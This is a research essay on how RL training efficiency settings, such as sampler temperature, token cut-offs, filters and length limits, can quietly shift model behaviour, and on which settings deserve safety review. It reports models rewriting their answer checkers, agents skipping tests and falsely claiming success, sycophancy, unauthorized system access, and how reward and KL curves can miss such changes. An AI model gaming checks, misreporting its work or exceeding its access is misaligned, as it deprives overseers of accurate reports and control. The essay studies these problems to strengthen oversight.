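Teams change these settings for different reasons. DeepSeek (2025), in its report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, uses a cut-off to keep extremely unlikely tokens out of training. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the choice of tokens to use generation more efficiently. Some teams may not have chosen their settings. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, infer from the code of one training system that its sampler can inherit a limit of 20 candidate tokens from the model's configuration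 file.

### A push that doesn't depend on the reward

Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give every response a reward of 1, with no baseline. Each time the sampler draws a token, the update raises that token's logit by $1-p_v$ and lowers every other logit by that token's own probability. On average, the push on each logit is $q_v-p_v$:

| Sampler | Probabilities when sampling | Average push on the three logits |
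|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | +0.183, −0.104, −0.078 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | −0.127, +0.034, +0.093 |
| Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | +0.067, +0.033, −0.1 |

At temperature 0.5 the model becomes more certain of the first token, even though no answer was better than another. Rounding errors cause the same drift, but here the gap between the two distributions is much larger. If the average advantage is negative, every sign in the table reverses and the model becomes less certain.

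The trainer can remove this push by applying the same temperature to its own probabilities. But at a low temperature, the sampler still rarely tries the third token, so there is little evidence about whether that token leads to better answers.

### Tokens that the sampler never draws

With a cut-off, the third token never appears in a rollout, so training can't reinforce it there, even if it would have led to a good answer. Its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other tokens. Suppose a model begins a clarifying question with probability 2% and otherwise starts answering. Without a cut-off, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one such question, but with top-p set to 0.95, none would.

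Importance weights can't correct the push caused by the token cut-off. In the example, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.9 for both kept tokens, so weighting shrinks the push by 10% without changing its direction. Weights can correct for temperature, because every token can still appear. At temperature 0.5 the ratios are 0.77, 1.53 and 4.6, and weighting by them cancels the push exactly. Capping the weights at 2 would bring back part of the push, with values of +0.034, +0.017 and −0.051 on the three tokens.

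DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler kept at each position and makes the trainer use the same list. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this as setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the trainer computes its probabilities. The sampler and trainer then both assign probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333 to the two kept tokens, and the push disappears. DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with this mask also preserved language consistency during training. For cut-offs, Wang and colleagues prove that this method gives the same update as Marek and Ryabinin's score centering.

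The trainer can also work out the list itself, but the two programs may disagree about tokens near the boundary. In Wang and colleagues' runs, 0.06% of the sampled tokens were missing from the trainer's list. The simplest option is to sample without the cut-off during training, as *Stale but Stable* did in its experiments.

### Why group averages don't cancel the push

GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group, but not over the tokens when the loss weights every token equally. For example, a group might contain three 500-token answers, two correct and one wrong, and a fourth response cut off at the 2,000-token limit. If the cut-off response counts as a failure, the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their average over tokens is −0.21, because the cut-off response contains 2,000 of the group's 3,500 tokens.

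If the trainer instead leaves the unfinished response out of the update but still counts it as a zero in the group average, the result is +0.17. How the trainer treats unfinished responses therefore determines whether the model moves toward the sampler's distribution or away from it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with mathematics problems, using two or three runs per setting. The table gives the average change in entropy per training step, in thousandths:

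| Sampler | Unfinished responses left out | Unfinished responses scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| The same cut-offs, also applied by the trainer | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −13.5 | +20.3 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −11.6 |

The effect reversed at temperature 1.2, which is strong evidence for the explanation because a sampler at that temperature is less certain than the trainer and should have the opposite effect. Under the token cut-offs, using exact importance weights left 98% of the difference between the two treatments in place. Making four clipped updates per batch increased that difference sevenfold.

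When only the sampler used the cut-offs and unfinished responses counted as failures, accuracy on new problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. When the trainer applied the same cut-offs, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps. Leaving out unfinished responses lowered entropy to 0.07, but accuracy still ended at about 65%, so the two errors did not harm accuracy equally over 100 steps.

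A 9-billion-parameter model lost 3.4 points in ten steps without a correction and gained 5.5 with one. The model had already trained for 20 steps with the uncorrected cut-offs, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. The effect also varies between models, as entropy in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model responded about an eighth as strongly as in the small Qwen model.

Adjusting the advantages to average zero over tokens delayed the rise in entropy by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it. The model tends to be less certain in its failed responses, so the cut-offs remove more probability there and the push away from the sampler is stronger. That push makes the model even less certain, which strengthens the next push.

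These results could explain some of the disagreement about overlong filtering. Two teams with the same length limit could see opposite effects from filtering if only one of them sampled with a token cut-off.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, 55 public recipes and reports disclose their training sampler, and seven of those used an adjusted sampler without correcting for it. Another 50, including most reports on large models, didn't disclose the settings, so the rate of uncorrected sampling in commercial training is unknown.

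### Which probability the sampler reports

An importance weight that corrects for temperature is accurate only if the sampler records the probabilities it sampled from. Yao, Liu and colleagues had to patch vLLM in August 2025 to get these adjusted probabilities because its v1 engine couldn't return them directly. vLLM now has a `processed_logprobs` setting that returns the values after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied, but it still returns the unadjusted values by default.

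With the default setting, the recorded probability is 0.6 for a token that the sampler drew with probability 0.783. The trainer also computes 0.6, so the ratio is 1, the correction has no effect, and nothing in the logs would look wrong.

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) tested a sampler temperature below the trainer's. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and sent new weights to the sampler only every 192 updates. The trainer stayed at temperature 1 and used capped importance weights. With the sampler also at 1, accuracy reached about 81%, collapsed around step 190 in all three runs, and ended between 47% and 61%. With the sampler at 0.8, the three corresponding runs ended at 85% or 86%, about as high as runs that refreshed the sampler twice as often.

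Pan suggests that the trainer's probabilities change more slowly on likely tokens, which a cooler sampler picks more often, so the importance weights stay reliable for longer. Cooling therefore allows fewer weight transfers, which saves time where transfers are slow. The importance weights are still needed, though. Without them, three runs at a temperature of 0.8 seemed stable for about a hundred steps and then collapsed, ending between 3% and 35%, even though they refreshed the sampler every 96 updates. A temperature of 0.6 was worse than 0.8 wherever Pan tried it, and no temperature kept training stable with 288 updates between transfers.

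### Training at different temperatures

When the sampler's weights are up to date, low temperatures have mostly hurt learning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model at temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, with both resulting models tested at 0.6. The model trained at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly. At low temperatures, the developers also saw entropy fall to nearly zero within about 100 steps, after which learning stalled. They suspect that when the answers in a group are very similar, the update concentrates on a few tokens. If the temperature is too high, however, more groups contain only wrong answers and provide no signal.

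*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found early training unstable at a temperature of 0.6 and more stable at 1.2, but notes that this may depend on the model. Pan's preference for 0.8 over 1.0 doesn't contradict these results, because the better temperature depends on how old the weights used for sampling are. A low temperature reduces variety at any lag, while a high one makes old samples harder to correct.

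Temperature's effect on the diversity of answers may not last. In experiments on coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that diversity converged to similar levels at different temperatures. Training failed when a low temperature made diversity start below that level. The best schedule started at a low temperature and then switched to a higher one, although small continuous changes could make training unstable.

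The temperature can also vary within a response. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a model to set its own temperature as it writes. The model learned to use higher temperatures at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. Early in training, its entropy stayed well above that of a model trained with standard GRPO.

There is less evidence on the chance that at least one of many answers is correct. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reinforcement learning method other than GRPO. A training temperature of 0.01 improved the accuracy of single answers but reduced the chance that at least one of several was correct. That temperature is extreme, and the method differs enough that the result may not carry over to GRPO.

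### Using another temperature after training

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* points out that when the sampling and training programs apply the same temperature, training improves the temperature-adjusted distribution. Users who sample at another temperature will get different behaviour. Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses a harmful request, and training at temperature 0.5 raises the refusal rate in the rollouts, and so in the training logs, to 98%. The odds of refusing are then 49 to 1. At temperature 1, the odds are the square root of that, 7 to 1, so the model refuses only 87.5% of the time.

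A real refusal depends on many tokens, so the size of the change is hard to predict. Teams can easily create such a gap by accident because they often use different settings for different purposes. For instance, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trained with top-p at 0.95 but validated at 0.7 to make the scores less noisy. Validating this way could miss unlikely behaviours that the model still produces in training.

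The temperature used after training seems to matter less for accuracy. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a base model got worse above temperature 1, while the version trained with reinforcement learning remained fairly stable, probably in part because its outputs have lower entropy. On one set of competition problems, the trained model's temperature had to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy at 0.6. But low entropy alone doesn't produce this stability. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that a model trained only to lower its entropy lost accuracy as the temperature rose, while models trained with reinforcement learning often gained.

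The temperature at test time also affects how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gave a trained 4-billion-parameter model 256 attempts at each of 120 competition problems. The model solved 58.3% of them at least once at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. According to *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), different temperatures solve different hard problems, so testing at only one temperature can understate what a model can do.

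For users who run DeepSeek-V3.2 themselves, NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95. Keeping a cut-off makes sense for a model trained with a mask, because training never directly lowers the probability of the tokens the mask removes. Without a cut-off, some of those tokens could reappear.

### Refusals and reward hacks

Several studies that varied the temperature after training found mixed effects on safety. In *SafeChain* (2025), one safety score for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changing top-p and top-k made little difference. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but found no clear effect in Mistral models. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter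 model trained with reinforcement learning was no more harmful at 1.0 than at 0.6.

Reward hacking can be more common at low temperatures. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to rewrite the function that checks its answers. It did so in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely token and in 85.0% at temperature 1. The hacking rate of a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone barely changed with temperature. A safety test at a single temperature can therefore miss behaviour that is more common at another.

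None of these experiments changed the temperature during training, so its effect on which hacks a model discovers can only be estimated by calculation. In the earlier example, a hack with a probability of 1% has a 47% chance of appearing in a group of 64 rollouts. If the hack depends on one token with a single alternative, that chance falls to about 19% at temperature 0.8 and rises to 75% at 1.2. With top-p at 0.95, the chance is zero until the token becomes more likely.

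Lowering the sampling temperature might therefore delay reward hacking, but it would delay finding a rare legitimate solution by just as much. It could also make a hack more frequent if that hack is already more likely than the alternatives. The programming tasks that Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used to study prompt order and group size would suit a direct test. The trainer would correct for the temperature so that only the choice of samples differed.

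## Which choices deserve safety review

A large training system has too many settings to check each one for safety. The settings most worth checking are those that change what the model learns, could plausibly encourage cheating, rushing or the loss of rarely practised good behaviour, and leave the training curves looking healthy. By that standard, the first to check are prompt order, how prompts and responses are filtered, and how unfinished runs are handled. Numerical mismatch and old samples are lower priorities because bad cases usually ruin training and people notice. Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors see some training records, but none of the announced assessments focuses mainly on these settings.

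### The eight cases side by side

| Choice | What changes in training | Behaviour it may favour | Do reward and KL curves show it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the loss by response length | A token counts for less in a longer response | Short successes and long failures | Hardly; it takes separate length curves for correct and wrong answers | Good for length, arithmetic only for cheating |
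| Clipping | Rare tokens lose their reinforcement first | Existing habits, less variety | Hardly; entropy shows it better | Good for entropy, disputed for accuracy |
| Limits on length and time | Unfinished runs count as failures or drop out | Rushing and guessing, or never finishing | Partly; reward may dip, but the reason stays hidden | Good for accuracy and length, one agent experiment on checking |
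| Filtering prompts and responses | The mixture of prompts changes, or slow responses disappear | Quick methods, and loss of behaviour the model had mastered | No; the discarded material leaves the logs too | Good for speed and accuracy, inference for safety |
| Prompt order and rollouts per prompt | Which updates come when, and how strongly a rare success counts | Earlier reward hacking | No; reward rises as hacking spreads | Direct, in small models |
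| Different software for generating and training | Updates drift toward or away from the sampler | Unknown; it depends on the sampler's errors | Reward shows severe cases, but KL may not | Strong for collapse, none for safety |
| Samples from older weights | Rewards reflect what an earlier model did | Unknown; lost habits may be slow to return | Reward shows severe cases, sometimes late | Strong for collapse, none for safety |
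| Temperature and token cut-offs | The model becomes more or less certain, and some tokens never appear | Likely openings over rare ones, such as a clarifying question | Partly; entropy shows the push but not the missing tokens | Strong for entropy and accuracy, none for safety during training |

### Ruined runs and quiet changes

A large mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, or a sampler running on very old weights, can ruin a model within a few hundred steps. That wastes compute, but nobody releases a model that can no longer solve its training problems. Milder cases are harder to judge because models with equal accuracy can still differ greatly in other ways, as they did in the experiments on old samples.

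Other faults look like progress because successful reward hacking raises the reward, and a filter that removes slow or already mastered material also removes it from the record. Verma describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a team watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop.

KL curves help less than one might hope. Programs often estimate KL from each sampled token's importance ratio $\rho$, in one of two ways:

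$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_3=(\rho-1)-\log\rho$$

If one token has a ratio of 2 and another 0.5, $K_1$ averages zero because the logarithms cancel, while $K_3$ averages 0.25. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, neither estimate showed the early decline when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and $K_1$ was even lower than in the run with exactly matching software. Both rose noticeably when the ratio used the sampler's recorded probabilities, so that is the version to plot.

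Even an accurate KL curve can obscure a change in how often a model cheats, because the curve averages over all tokens and a single token can decide whether the model cheats. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains one point where the model chooses between solving the problem and rigging the tests, and the chance of rigging rises from 1% to 50%. The KL divergence at that token is about 1.6, which adds only 0.0016 to the average per token. That is about the same size as the 0.0015 gap that rounding and routing differences alone produced between two programs running the same mixture-of-experts model.

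### Four tests

A choice seems to deserve review before a run when all of these hold:

1. It changes the average update that the model receives.
2. The change could plausibly favour a behaviour that matters for safety, such as hacking the reward, rushing, or dropping good conduct that the model rarely practises.
3. The reward and KL curves would look normal.
4. The effect would last into the model that people use.

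A choice deserves safety review only if it changes the model's updates, which excludes speedups proven to leave them unchanged. Exact speculative decoding needs only a check that the code is exact. Discarding degenerate groups after generation also needs no review if the loss has no KL penalty. Updates have to be compared at every step of training, not only in total. Training on easy problems first uses the same problems as a random order, but it changes the update at each step, and a model that starts reward hacking at step 50 spends the remaining steps practising it.

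Almost every setting, including the learning rate and the batch size, changes the update somehow, so a reviewer also needs a plausible explanation of how a change could cause harm. The explanation should fit in a sentence or two. For example, if the batch excludes runs that time out, an agent that can't finish does better to keep going than to report that it is stuck. The test relies on the reviewer's imagination, though, and few people would have predicted that random rewards would make a Qwen model write more Python. As a safeguard, a team could run its behavioural tests on a few randomly chosen changes that seemed harmless.

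The condition about curves focuses safety review on problems that would otherwise get little attention, since engineers investigate a collapsing run anyway. A team can also reduce the number of choices that need review by recording more. For instance, if it plots the success rate on safety prompts separately, it can see when a filter weakens refusals.

Whether an effect lasts is the hardest thing to judge. Later training may weaken it, and users may sample at a different temperature or on different software. But a behaviour that no longer appears in the final tests may still be there. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that if a model secretly pursued its own goals, developers could probably detect this at some point during training, but much less easily in the finished model. The author is very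 uncertain but puts the chance that both claims are true above roughly 50%. If that is even plausible, it makes sense to assume that an effect lasts until someone shows that it doesn't.

### A ranking

The ranking below is a reasoned judgement, and no experiment has compared the eight cases directly.

| Rank | Choice | Changes the update | Route to unsafe behaviour | Curves miss it | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
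| 1 | Prompt order and rollouts per prompt | Yes | Shown in experiments | Yes | Probably |
| 2 | Filtering prompts and responses | Usually | Plausible | Yes | Probably |
| 3 | Limits on length and time | Yes | Plausible, with a little evidence | Mostly | Probably |
| 4 | Temperature and token cut-offs | Yes; correction removes only the push | Plausible | Partly | Depends on users' settings |
| 5 | Dividing the loss by length | Yes | Possible | Mostly | Probably |
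| 6 | Clipping | Yes | Possible | Mostly, but entropy shows it | Probably |
| 7 | Samples from older weights | Yes | Unclear | Only mild cases | Unclear |
| 8 | Different software | Yes | Unclear | Only mild cases | Unclear |

Prompt order and group size rank first because they are the only choices for which researchers have varied the setting and seen reward hacking start earlier or later. Permanently removing safety prompts might rank first if potential harm were the only criterion, because training could then never correct a decline in safe behavior. One good experiment on how filtering affects refusals could easily move it from second place to first.

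Length limits rank high for safety review mainly because of their effect on agents. If a mathematics model rushes, a benchmark will show the extra wrong answers, but a rushed agent may skip the tests and report success, and a check of only the final result may not catch this.

The bottom four choices in the table are nearly tied. Clipping might belong higher, since Golechha and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, along with the group size, when they wanted models to learn to hack. Using old samples also delays any monitoring based on training rollouts, which the table doesn't account for.

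This ranking would change with the kind of training. If the training mixture contains no safety prompts, filtering can't remove any. Prompt order would be much less worrying if the reward had no loopholes, though a team can rarely be sure of that.

Settings also interact. For example, token cut-offs and the treatment of unfinished responses interacted in their effect on entropy, which a review of either setting alone would have missed. One of the four main questions in Gholipour and colleagues' survey is which speedups combine safely and which worsen staleness, numerical mismatch or statistical bias. Teams that change two of the top four settings together would do well to review the combination.

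### The case against review

Controlled experiments on large models take too much computing time. The 11-day ByteDance run mentioned at the beginning took about 34,000 processor-hours, and comparing two settings with five runs each would take ten times that. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 processor-hours for all their runs, or 28 per run, because their models were small. Small models are an imperfect substitute, since several of the effects described above differed between models.

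A system with 1,000 settings has nearly 500,000 pairs of settings, so no team can rule out harmful interactions by testing every pair.

Safety review of efficiency choices seems unnecessary for behaviour that is easy to test. A test on the finished model catches bad behaviour whatever caused it, and it covers settings that no reviewer thought of. If refusals have dropped, the team can fix the problem by adding training data, without learning which filter was responsible.

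The argument for relying on later tests and fixes is weaker for behaviour that tests measure poorly, such as the misconduct that Anthropic's researchers produced by training a large model on hackable environments. Late fixes can also hide a problem instead of removing it. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* gives the example of a developer who notices alarming reasoning and responds by training on nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough rounds the developer is in effect training the model to look good to its overseers.

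A further objection is that the reward matters more than any of these settings. Every hack in the prompt-order experiments needed a loophole, and closing it would have stopped the hack under any order. Deng and colleagues reply that closing loopholes gets harder as models become more capable and environments more complex. Both points are fair, but a team with only one week before a run should probably spend it working on the checker.

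These arguments are decisive against reviewing everything, but much weaker against giving a handful of changes per run a few extra checks, mostly on small models.

### What a review could involve

The easiest part is a change log. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that developers record each decision they make during a run and what prompted it, such as an instability or a worrying test result. The same record could cover efficiency settings. An entry might read: "Step 400: We raised rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 because too few groups had mixed rewards. Hacking could start earlier. We will run the hack detector on the next five checkpoints."

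The log should record the values the programs actually used, including any the sampler inherits from the model's files. Verma recommends a manifest for every run and lists what to check first for common symptoms. When outputs change after a speedup, for example, the first check is to measure the KL divergence from 16-bit rollouts and look for tokens routed to different experts.

For a change near the top of the ranking, the team can train *paired runs* that differ only in that setting. Starting both from a copy of the same checkpoint, including the optimizer's memory, removes some of the noise and saves the cost of the earlier steps. Several random seeds are still necessary. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a test score between seeds, and each setting gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference is

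$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

when the runs are independent. Suppose the rate of false completion claims varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Three runs per setting give a standard error of 1.6 points, and ten give 0.9. A true increase of 3 points would be hard to establish with three runs and fairly clear with ten. Giving both settings the same seeds helps at first, but less as the runs diverge.

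Filters also need a *random control*, which discards the same number of responses as the filter but chooses them at random. Suppose a filter drops the slowest fifth of responses, and the trained agents skip their tests in 4% of tasks without a filter, 5% with random discarding and 9% with the real filter. Having less data would account for one percentage point of the increase, and the choice of which responses to discard would account for the other four. The control should drop as many responses from each prompt as the filter does, or the two will also differ in their mixture of prompts. The researchers who tested early stopping and those who tested selecting responses by reward used random controls, but only to measure accuracy and efficiency.

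To check for harm from numerical mismatch, a team can compare the faster software with a short run on exactly matching software. If the two runs score and behave alike, the faster software has probably done no harm so far, though some mismatched runs collapse only late. This check is slow, so it makes more sense after a change of sampler, precision or model than before every run.

*Tests on intermediate checkpoints* are useful for all eight choices. They could measure how often the model hacks its reward, runs its tests, admits that work is unfinished, refuses harmful requests and asks about ambiguous ones. Running these checkpoint tests on the serving software, at more than one temperature, would also show whether an effect is likely to reach users.

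Small test sets can give misleading results. Verma mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. For a rare failure, a team needs roughly 2,300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. But 100 prompts can still be enough to catch a jump from 1% to 20%, the kind of change a newly discovered hack can cause.

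*Simulation* can narrow down the recipes before any of these runs. When Deng and colleagues used their simulator to compare eight prompt orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. The simulator can only predict behaviour that a detector can label, so it cannot predict a hack that nobody has thought of.

If a team tries 20 recipes and keeps the one with the fewest detected hacks, it may pick the recipe whose hacks the detector is most likely to miss. One remedy is to hold back some tests during selection and run them only on the chosen recipe.

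### What outsiders can review today

Reports on open models such as *Olmo 3* describe their training in detail, but most reports on large models leave out the sampling settings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training details among the information the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document how they trained them. The documentation must cover the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model optimizes for, and the relevance of its parameters. Regulators can ask for it, but companies don't have to publish it. A filter that changes the mixture of prompts could reasonably count as a key design choice, though the Act doesn't mention such filters by name.

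Until recently, external evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Training settings could affect an agent's motives, but the assessment focused on what agents might do and whether safeguards would stop them.

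Access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. A team with this access could in principle ask which prompts a filter removed and why.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, under which assessors receive checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. Their tasks differ:

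- Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI will provide records of its interventions during training, which is close to the change log described above. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the project as six people for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints and training rollouts.
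- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can read many transcripts from past training runs but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

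METR's assessment seems the most likely to detect an effect of the choices in the table, because it covers rollouts from a real run. Finding the cause would be harder. METR could see that an agent had started to skip its tests, but it would need a comparison run, or at least a record of changed settings, to trace this to a time limit or a filter.

Critics think the access is too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised, and Mowshowitz argues that it doesn't meet the chief executive's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which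 might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

To make sense of training rollouts, a reviewer needs to know the objective, the group size, the batch size, the clipping limits, and whether the developer removes bad rollouts or gives them a low reward. Companies have a reason to guard these settings. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* points out that a company can protect a large dataset by keeping it on its own machines, but a reviewer can easily remember an algorithmic detail and repeat it to others. Confidentiality agreements are the standard protection. The post also suggests starting with old runs, whose details matter less to competitors, or with the short stretch of training between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

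That second idea suits efficiency settings well. If a model's behaviour changed between two checkpoints, the log for that stretch of training would probably list only a few changes, and the developer could rerun the stretch with each one reversed.

### Faults that companies have disclosed

The clearest public example of a changed reward altering a released model is an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the behaviour. Offline tests and a trial with users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery. It released the update and withdrew it within days.

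The cause was a new reward, unrelated to speed, but the case would have met all four tests for review. It changed what training rewarded, and flattery is an obvious way to raise approval ratings. The usual measurements looked fine, and the effect reached users.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet, which is a fault in testing rather than training. The company also blames two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says it is studying how misalignment arises. Deng and colleagues cite the same post for reports that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or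 fix them.

According to *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, employees of AI developers tend to believe they can trace nearly all current failures to a local cause, such as bad training examples or a broken reward model. The author worries that busy teams have an incentive to reach that conclusion. The conclusion may often be true, but a team that stops looking once it finds a broken reward model would miss a filter or a length limit that made the damage worse.

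No company seems to have publicly traced a behavioural fault in a released model to one of the eight choices. Such faults may be rare, or small next to the effects of data and rewards. Perhaps nobody has run the comparison, since a developer that fixes a fault with more training data has little commercial reason to find out which setting contributed to it.
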